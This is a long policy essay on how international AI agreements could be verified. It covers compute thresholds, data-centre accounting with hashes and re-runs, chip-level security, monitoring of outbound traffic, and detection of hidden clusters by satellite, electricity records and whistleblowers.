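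Military and civilian AI systems are hard to tell apart at present. A model that summarises hospital records looks much like one that summarises intercepted radio messages. Military and civilian developers use the same kinds of chips and the same training methods. Converting a model from one use to the other can require only copying it to a different network and giving it new instructions. Vaynman and Volpe expect that any signs of a system's purpose would be in its code, where only an inspector with access to its inner workings could find them.

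AI is also highly integrated. Armed forces can use it in intelligence, logistics, maintenance and targeting, businesses use it for almost anything that involves text or images, and copying a finished model costs very little. A government that let a rival inspect one model might therefore expose the strengths and weaknesses of a dozen systems built on it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges of detection and disclosure.

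That verdict is a forecast, because AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and propulsion, and AI is arguably one of these. The forecast also concerns AI software, not the data centres that run it, which are far easier to observe.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, because other states can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the machine behind it. But they discover a violation only after the damage is done. The Shenzhen understanding is already a limit on behaviour, but other states can't tell from the effects of an attack whether an officer or software launched it.

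### Lines that both sides can recognise

To limit behaviour without a detailed treaty, the parties need a rule that each can expect the other to understand. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed that opponents who can hardly talk to each other tend to settle on something conspicuous, even if it is arbitrary or favours one side. An army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe that it will stand there. If it retreats a mile past the river, it has no obvious place left to stop. Similarly, a negotiator who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm, but at 49 the other side will assume that he will keep conceding.

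Schelling concludes that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His main example is poison gas in the Second World War. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which the two sides had no way of settling, while "no gas" avoided them. The United States used no atomic weapons in the Korean War, and Schelling thinks a tacit limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to stabilise.

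Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If an army may use ten nuclear weapons, he asks, why not eleven, or twenty? If it may use them on airfields, why not on bridges? Opponents who bargain through their actions can't easily convey such detailed terms. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons smaller than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners hoped that the small ones would escape the taboo. They didn't, because by then everybody regarded nuclear weapons as a separate class regardless of the size of the explosion, as he recalled in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*.

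This kind of explanation is easy to give after a limit has held, because any line that armies respected for years will look conspicuous in hindsight. Schelling wrote that his analysis only helps to show where to look for a limit, and gives no new estimate of how likely opponents are to find one.

The word "major" in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding fails Schelling's test, because operations come in every size. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does better, since both governments know what a nuclear weapon is. But Schelling's successful limits were also hard to break unnoticed, which is true of neither AI commitment. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, and an atomic explosion can be detected without inspection. A conspicuous rule helps rivals agree on what they have promised, but they may still not know whether anyone is keeping it.

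One weakness of a ceiling on computing power is that it falls on a continuous scale, with no natural boundary between a training run just below it and one just above. A signed agreement can make up for this by specifying the figure. Schelling noted that even negotiators who can talk freely drift towards round numbers, but the interwar naval treaties limited warships' tonnage and gun calibre to figures that nobody would have guessed without reading them. Those limits held for over a decade, partly because battleships are easy to measure.

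### The same aim, written as four different limits

The wording of a limit can help verification as much as the agreed inspections do. Coe and Vaynman compare two ways of keeping a country from building nuclear weapons. A ban on producing the nuclear material requires inspectors to visit a few large plants, which work slowly and are hard to disguise. If the country may produce the material but not make bombs with it, inspectors may need access to many military bases, where a small team could do the forbidden work quickly and pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this logic, providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

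The four AI limits below also differ in where the evidence lies.

| Limit | What outsiders can see | What inspectors would need to see | How a party could keep the letter and defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human launches every major attack | The attack, its timing and its scale | Orders, command software and what the officer knew when approving | An officer approves a whole day of attacks at breakfast and software chooses the targets, or commanders split one big attack into many small ones |
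| No autonomous weapons in a named sea area | Ships and aircraft in the area, and some submarines | The control software on board, and whether a weapon can fire without an operator | Keep an operator on the line who has no real say, or station autonomous missiles just outside the area and fire in |
| No training run above a compute threshold | Large data centres, their power supply and some chip purchases | How many chips each site has and what they have been calculating | Train several smaller models and combine them, or get more out of each calculation with better algorithms |
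| No release before an agreed test | The date on which a model becomes available to the public | The model, the full test results and proof that the released version is the tested one | Use the model inside the company without releasing it, or train it to pass the test |

Of the four limits, the limit on attacks has the worst trade-off between inspection and secrecy. An inspector would have to watch a working command post, which holds the secrets an enemy wants most. Inspectors faced the same problem at Saddam Hussein's palaces, where the evidence and the secrets were in the same rooms. Secure records of human approval might let a military show some of the evidence without admitting inspectors, but the records would still have to establish that the approval was more than a formality.

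The sea limit is easier to observe because it has a boundary on the map, but the word "autonomous" removes much of that advantage, since a patrol aircraft can photograph a drone boat without learning whether an operator controls its gun. The parties could avoid this problem by banning all uncrewed vessels from the area, armed or not. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles in the interwar years, including civilian ones, so that inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The economic cost would have been absurdly high. Keeping survey craft and robot minesweepers out of one stretch of sea for a month would cost far less, though the ban would still be hard to check under water.

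If inspectors are still needed, a geographic boundary also limits what they see. Vaynman and Volpe cite the Korean armistice, which let inspection teams count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the Egypt-Israel peace treaty, which confined inspections to certain zones.

A compute threshold works like the broad ban on vehicles. If it applies to every large training run, civilian or military, inspectors don't need to know what a model is for, so the problem of distinguishability goes away. The problem of integration remains, because the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency. Engineers are therefore working on privacy-preserving devices that would report how much computing took place without revealing its content, much as the sensor at the missile plant was meant to detect a banned missile without examining the others.

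A requirement to test models before release is unusual because rivals can detect a flagrant breach without inspectors. A company that releases an untested model can't hide the fact for long. But by the time rivals detect the breach, the public has the model, and if the developer has published the underlying file, nobody can recall the copies. The requirement also doesn't restrict a company that never releases its best model and uses it only for its own research.

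### Data centres and weapons

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe about verifying some agreements. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they rate how verifiable several possible agreements are today and would be after five years of serious effort. Rules about what happens in data centres go from unverifiable to verifiable, while the rating for rules about AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited".

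Limits on AI in data centres are easier to check than limits on AI in weapons. AI runs on chips, and it is easier to attach a control to a physical object than to data or an algorithm. Harack and colleagues propose installing verification hardware in data centres and building another data centre, checked by both sides, where calculations could confirm compliance without revealing secrets. Weapons are mobile, and their owners use them for highly sensitive purposes. Checking a rule about how a weapon's software behaves would require the owner to reveal details that it would never willingly show an enemy, and Harack and colleagues see technical obstacles as well as political ones.

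The favourable rating for data centres is a judgement about equipment that states have yet to build and install on the necessary scale. Harack and colleagues do want their proposals to work even if four difficult assumptions all come true. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work.

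The first two assumptions also support an objection to limits on computing power. Such limits use computing power as a stand-in for danger, but the same amount of computing power can produce more dangerous models over time. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a training run at the threshold produces a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Inspectors could correctly certify full compliance while models became as dangerous as those the agreement was meant to prevent.

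The parties could lower the threshold every year to keep up. But a lower threshold would bring smaller data centres under inspection, and there are many more of those, doing a greater variety of private and military work. Owners would have more reason to refuse inspection with each reduction, because inspectors would see more of that work. The parties could regulate what the chips calculate as well as how much, which is closer to the real danger, but the verification equipment would then have to collect more information about the work. A small model that picks targets for a drone may need so little computing power to train that it would fall below any practical threshold.

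## Checking the computing power that parties declare

Suppose the United States and China agree on a compute threshold. Each gives the other a list of its large data centres, the number of chips in each, and an account of what those chips did last month. The other side then has to check whether the account is true without seeing the models, data or code involved.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into four questions. Did each data centre's operator do the work it declared? Did that work obey the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? And does the party have any large data centres, or thousands of scattered chips, that it hasn't declared? If inspectors can answer all four, they know whether the party has broken the rules on a large scale, here meaning with thousands of advanced chips running for months. The RAND paper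 draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not yet been peer reviewed.

A party that wants to cheat will pick the check it is most likely to beat, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check will catch it. Perfect records from declared data centres help little if the party can hide another one, and finding hidden sites takes different methods. A party could also split a violation, doing half in spare hours at a declared site and half at a hidden one, so that each half is too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for this, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

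### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues looked at more than 20 methods and grouped the most promising into six layers. Any one layer, if fully built, could be enough to answer all four questions.

| Layer | What inspectors learn from it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Which code and data each chip ran | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
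| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | The fastest links are hard to tap, and encrypted data is useless without the keys |
| Power and other sensors | How hard the chips worked, judging by electricity, heat or electromagnetic signals | Small undeclared jobs disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
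| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports, hacked files | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people need little new equipment and are also useful for finding hidden sites. The other three need technology that engineers have yet to build or test, and they are less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Taps and sensors both produce data that has to be analysed on computers that both sides trust. If the parties can't build such computers, both layers lose much of their value.

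### One month in one data centre

In an invented example, a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The operator declares that each chip spent 500 hours training a new model and 150 hours answering customers' requests, and was idle for the remaining 70.

The operator first records the training run. Every half hour, it saves a snapshot of the model, along with the code and data used since the last snapshot, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. It keeps these files and sends the inspectors a hash of each, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The operator therefore can't change the record later without being detected, and the inspectors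 learn nothing about the model from the hashes.

Devices attached to the machines record what the chips are doing. A network tap copies some of the data passing between chips, and a power sensor logs how much electricity they draw. The operator will suspect that the devices are being used to spy, and the inspectors will suspect the operator of tampering with them. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices with simple, published designs and sealed cases, keeping them off the internet, and regularly inspecting a random sample.

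Power sensors are easier to build than data taps. A tap on a server's connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, and a tap on the links between individual chips would fill it in a second or less, so taps can keep only a random sample of the data. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that the chips ran the declared program and nothing else.

At the end of the month, the inspectors choose, say, 20 of the 1,000 segments at random. The operator takes those files to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and run the chips, so they can rely on the results. The operator controls the room, blocks radio signals, searches everyone who leaves, and lets out only an agreed answer, which may be as short as "pass" or "fail".

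The cluster loads a snapshot, repeats the half hour of training that followed, and compares the result with the next snapshot. Each half-hour segment originally took 5,000 chip-hours, so a cluster of 500 equally efficient chips would need ten hours to repeat one segment and a little over eight days to repeat all 20. The cluster can also use the same files to check whether the training followed the rules, by testing the model for dangerous abilities or searching the training data for banned biological sequences.

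A re-run rarely matches the original exactly, because chips round numbers off and may add them in a different order each time. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, which leaves some room for cheating. A re-run can show that the declared steps lead to the declared result, but not that the operator actually took those steps. The operator could have made up a consistent training history to hide the real one. Baker and colleagues describe extra tests that would make this harder, but they don't know which would be enough.

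The last step is to add up the hours, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The inspectors estimate how long the declared work should have taken and how much power it should have used. If the chips drew full power during the 70 supposedly idle hours, 700,000 chip-hours are unexplained. If the training could have finished in 400 hours instead of 500, the operator has to explain why its code was so slow, because the extra million chip-hours are enough to hide another job. To make these comparisons, inspectors need to predict how fast a given program can run on given chips and how much electricity it will use, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem.

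Even a good prediction has a margin of error. If the margin is 5 percent, a party with ten data centres like this one could use the equivalent of 5,000 chips all year for undeclared work without exceeding it. Baker and colleagues define use on that scale as large. They accept that external devices are imprecise and consider them most suitable for the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms let a party do more with a small hidden share of its computing power.

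If everything works, the inspectors end up with the number of chips, their hours and power use, a list of hashes, and a short verdict on each test. The model, the code, the training data and the customers' messages leave the operator's control only to enter the trusted cluster. If the chips encrypt what they send each other, however, the operator has to share the keys with the equipment that analyses the taps, which could make the operator's data easier to steal.

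### Chips that report on their own work

The chips could also record their own work. Many already have a feature called secure boot, which is supposed to let a chip start only with approved software. The parties could approve software that signs a certificate for every job, identifying the model, code and data. Inspectors would then have direct evidence of what the chip did and wouldn't need to infer it from power readings. A stricter version would block forbidden jobs, which would enforce the agreement as well as verify it.

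In such a scheme, inspectors depend on the chips they are inspecting. The Americans would have to trust Huawei's chips, and the Chinese would have to trust Nvidia's. Even hardware from trusted makers has had security flaws. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so the chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

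The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose avoid part of this problem by leaving the checking to a separate, simpler processor, housed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. Both sides still have to trust the processor and the case. The two sides could design both together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it hard to hide a weakness. If they can't cooperate that closely, each could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Each side could also build the cases for the other's chips, since it wants those cases to be hard for the other side to open.

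A government can attack a device in its possession with equipment that ordinary criminals don't have. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such attacks are hard to carry out on a large scale, because technicians would have to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. He considers a backdoor added at the design stage or in the factory more serious, since it reaches a whole production run. Inspectors therefore need to test new devices as well as watch those already in use.

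### How many devices to test

Testing a device thoroughly can destroy it, so inspectors can test only a few. Aarne and Petrie suggest choosing one finished device in every 1,000 at random. If p is the chance that inspectors choose any particular device, and a cheat has slipped n compromised devices into the supply, the chance that they choose at least one of these is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each compromised device has a probability of 1 − p of escaping. Raising this to the power n gives the probability that they all escape, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that at least one doesn't. With 1,000 compromised devices and a rate of 1 in 1,000, all of them escape 37 percent of the time, so the inspectors pick at least one 63 percent of the time. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote gives the right formula and figure but mistakenly describes it as the chance of picking none.)

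It makes no difference to this result whether the factory produced a hundred thousand devices or ten million, as long as the inspectors test the same fraction. The number of compromised devices matters a great deal:

| Compromised devices | Chance of choosing at least one at a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | 95 percent |

In Gan's model, a 32 percent chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating. Sampling at this rate gives that chance once a cheat has compromised about 380 devices. A secret training run would need more devices than that, so sampling is a useful defence against it. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, and inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

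The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every compromised device they test. If they recognise only half of them, the 63 percent falls to 39. If the test is reliable, checking three devices in 1,000 instead of one would raise the 63 percent to 95.

The same calculation applies to the 20 segments in the invented data centre, with n as the number of segments inspected and p as the share that are false. If the operator falsified a tenth of its training record, 20 re-runs have an 88 percent chance of including a false segment. If it falsified one segment in a hundred, the chance is 18 percent.

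### A fingerprint of everything that leaves the building

Inspectors could watch the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world instead of watching every chip. A secret training run is of limited use to a party that can't get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a device that sits on those cables, calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends them to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the traffic itself.

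Later the inspectors pick a hash and ask the operator to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of data, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If the model answered one customer in 120 tokens and the next in 70, the first hash covers the whole of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator takes both requests to a verification facility, which runs the model again, assembles the same 150 packets and calculates their hash. If this hash matches the one the inspectors picked, the data centre sent out what the operator declared. With 3,200 such challenges, inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record if one record in 1,000 were false, however much traffic the data centre handles.

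Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because a passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre and gives each side a copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes in transit.

The device also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the technical details of its traffic. For example, choosing port 5000 instead of 5001 for a connection passes on one bit of information. The device overwrites such details with random numbers. Each side contributes to these numbers and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the outcome. To remove most of what the operator could signal through the timing of packets, the device releases them on a fixed schedule.

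Operators also worry that inspectors might guess what a hash stands for. If each hash covered a single token, inspectors could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens from its hash within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or covering many packets with one hash.

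The cost looks modest. Cankaya and colleagues assume a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and deliberately wasteful storage. They calculate that the operator would have to keep about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year, on hard drives costing some €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. The detection rates are also calculations. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre, and they write that the system still needs testing in practice. They note that other engineers have built and used the main components at full speed, for example to monitor trading on stock exchanges.

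The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its answers exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use these to hide about a tenth of a bit in every token. In the worst case, where the operator manipulates every answer in a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would close most of the gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software in 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

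The design also assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables. The operator owns the building and could try to signal by radio, through the power lines or with heat, so somebody has to watch the site as well. And the device can't prevent a secret calculation whose result is very short. By faking hardware failures at a normal rate, an operator could send out about 1,000 bits a day, roughly a sentence of text. That is far too little to move a model, but enough to report whether an experiment had worked. A party could also train a secret model and keep it inside the data centre to do research. To catch that, inspectors would still need to account for the chips' hours.

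### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often replace it. For example, a chip that proves its location needs a secret key that even a government can't extract. In November 2024, they thought chips that secure were at least two years away. But inspectors could already visit a data centre, count the chips, compare a random sample with a register and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips.

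Inspectors with access to the chips can also do without software that recognises what a chip is doing. Machines training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, but they need to exchange very little to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could therefore divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, leave the connections within each group fast, and restrict the connections between groups. The groups could still serve customers, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and the inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The method may become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

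The argument is convincing for counting and watching chips. A reliable count also supports every other check, because it gives inspectors a total to compare with the declared hours. But inspectors can't see what a chip is calculating by looking at it, and re-running the declared work still requires a trusted cluster, which Scher and Thiergart themselves call a tall order. More access doesn't make an agreement easier to reach, either. It replaces an engineering problem with the political one that Coe and Vaynman described, since the rival's inspectors would walk through buildings that may also house secret military work.

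Scher and Thiergart also write that, ideally, monitoring and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. With the 5 percent margin in the invented example, a party could use only a twentieth of its chips, so the run would take about 20 times as long. Reaching 100 times would require a margin of 1 percent. They add that weaker checks can still be useful in combination.

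Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings come from his reading of published research, and where sources disagreed he took the more cautious view. These are the ones that matter most for declared data centres:

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Inspecting sites, reading cloud providers' billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
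| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, locating chips by software, recognising AI training when the operator tries to disguise it |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting calculations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, Aarne and Petrie's checking processor |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Large training runs that start only when several governments have signed |

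The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are mainly in the third row. The tools in the first row are less precise than they may sound. A power meter can show that a data centre is running a heavy workload, but that workload could be a climate simulation rather than AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that recognises AI training has reached 95 percent accuracy, but that was on machines whose operators weren't trying to fool it.

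Ansari cites an estimate that checks inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had them. Work started today would finish between 2032 and 2034. Harack and colleagues expected rules for data centres to become verifiable after five years of serious effort, which looks optimistic if the parties wait for new chips. Adding a checking processor to chips already in use could be faster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that proves a chip's location would take one or two years to develop and about one more to produce and install, if inspectors can get to the chips.

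None of these works reports a field test of the whole chain, from the operator's first hash to the final count of hours. The closest is a pilot that Baker and colleagues mention. In it, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot relied on security features already in commercial chips. It addressed only one of the four questions, whether a model has certain properties, and its participants had chosen to work together.

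Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. They cite $4.1 million in grants for checking processors in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware in 2025. Cankaya and colleagues think a small demonstration of their device would need one server to do the work, a second to verify it, and the device between them. They think this would cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

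## Searching for computing power that parties hide

Even if inspectors account for every chip in every data centre that China has declared, China may have another data centre that it left off the list. A party that wanted to exceed a compute limit would choose such a site, because checks that start from the declaration would miss it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

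A hidden data centre needs the same chips, power and cooling as a declared one, and people to build and run it. Any of these can reveal it, but a small site produces much less evidence than a large one. Researchers usually measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

### What satellites can see

Analysts can estimate a data centre's power capacity from satellite images, as they did for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the site's capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts (MW). Cottier and Bye's employer, the research institute Epoch AI, counted and measured the cooling units in the images, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. It used the units' size to calculate how much heat they could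 remove, and then how much electricity the site could use. The site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW) pointed to a similar figure. The images didn't show the chips, so Epoch estimated from Huawei's sales that they amounted to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Huawei had announced the site, which made it easy to find, but researchers have also found large projects that nobody announced. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recalls that researchers used open sources to discover 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. But a picture of a silo doesn't show whether there is a missile inside. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* reports speculation that China wanted the silos seen, as part of a "shell game" to obscure the size of its arsenal. A government could similarly obscure how much computing power it has by building empty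 data halls with working cooling towers.

A party could also hide chips underground or in an ordinary-looking factory. Satellites may detect the digging, but Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite surveillance may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

Small sites are hard to recognise even if nobody disguises them. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but it fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site a tenth as large, however, can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

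Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that this figure rests on a single analysis, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Epoch warns that its own map of American data centres may miss sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

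### Electricity bills and sales records

A data centre uses almost as much electricity at three in the morning as at noon, which makes it stand out in a utility's records. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run through the night, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A data centre that draws only 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100 chips, is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

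The suspected country also holds the utility records, and a government willing to hide a data centre could falsify them. It could also generate the power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate. The work chips do per watt is also growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need about a quarter of the electricity after three years.

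Sales records are useful for sites of any size, because every hidden chip came from a factory. Epoch counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number without a known owner to about a million. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is 100 times the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch has identified the buildings that house the chips for only 15 percent of them.

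New chips are easier to track than old ones. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, they would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began. A party could try to build a secret chip factory, but the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

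### People who know about the site

Intelligence services can intercept messages, break into computer networks and recruit agents. The people running a secret project can respond by keeping their plans off those networks and telling each worker as little as possible. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, but they don't estimate how small a site would have to be to escape detection by these methods.

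The more people know about a secret data centre, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99 percent with 500 people but about 39 percent with 50. In practice the chance would be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and could threaten their families. Even so, Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could still work if a party spread its training over many small sites.

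*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous reporting channels and, if possible, strong incentives to use them. It also suggests that world leaders declare work on a covert project a serious offence, even under orders, and that investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join. Such stings could work against companies and smugglers, but a government is unlikely to let foreign agents run them on its territory and has no reason to run one against its own project.

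Interviews have a similar problem. A technician who installed cooling equipment might mention a building that isn't on the list, but perhaps not if an official from her own government is in the room.

### A register of every cluster above 16 chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a limit far too low to police by satellite. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. It would also require a party to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000.

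| Size in H100-equivalents | Time needed for 10^24 calculations | When authorities should have registered such clusters | How hard the drafters expect them to be to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably relatively easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

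The timetable comes from an appendix, and it conflicts with the treaty text, which gives parties 120 days to register every cluster above 16.

Whether anyone could enforce this threshold depends on who is hiding the chips. Against a company or a university, a government that wants to comply can demand declarations, search sales records and send the police. If the government is cheating, foreign inspectors can't rely on any of this. For clusters of 16 chips, the drafters expect foreign inspectors to get useful evidence mainly from supply records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and ordinary sales records won't show where those went.

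Missing a single cluster of 16 chips would do little harm, because it would take two years to reach the banned amount of computation. But 63 such clusters contain about 1,000 chips, which cost about $31 million and could reach that amount in 12 days if they were used together without losing efficiency. This is a real weakness because developers are getting better at training models across scattered sites.

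The drafters set the ban at 10^24 calculations because they expect models trained with fewer to be safe with 2025 algorithms. A training run 100 times that limit would take 1,000 hidden chips more than three years, or 10,000 chips about four months. So for now, a party that wanted to train a far more powerful model in secret would probably need a site large enough for satellites to find.

This protection won't last if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. A single invention can also speed up the decline. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

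The draft treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. But researchers can do much of that work with few chips, so it leaves even less physical evidence than a data centre. The drafters are counting on having few people to watch. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and probably only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced models. The drafters concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

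A limit of 16 chips is still useful, even if inspectors would miss most small violations. If they found 5,000 undeclared chips, they could prove a breach without showing what the chips had been computing. A limit of 10,000, the number at which satellite detection starts to become reliable, would make those 5,000 chips legal.

### Could a party hide a data centre under the sea?

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney for two years, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater data centres off Hainan.

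A secret cluster on the seabed would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing submarine power cables could easily carry, and the sea would provide the cooling. It would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour. Many repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a connector by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule underwater. A state could install many spare parts and connections, but this would take considerable money and time.

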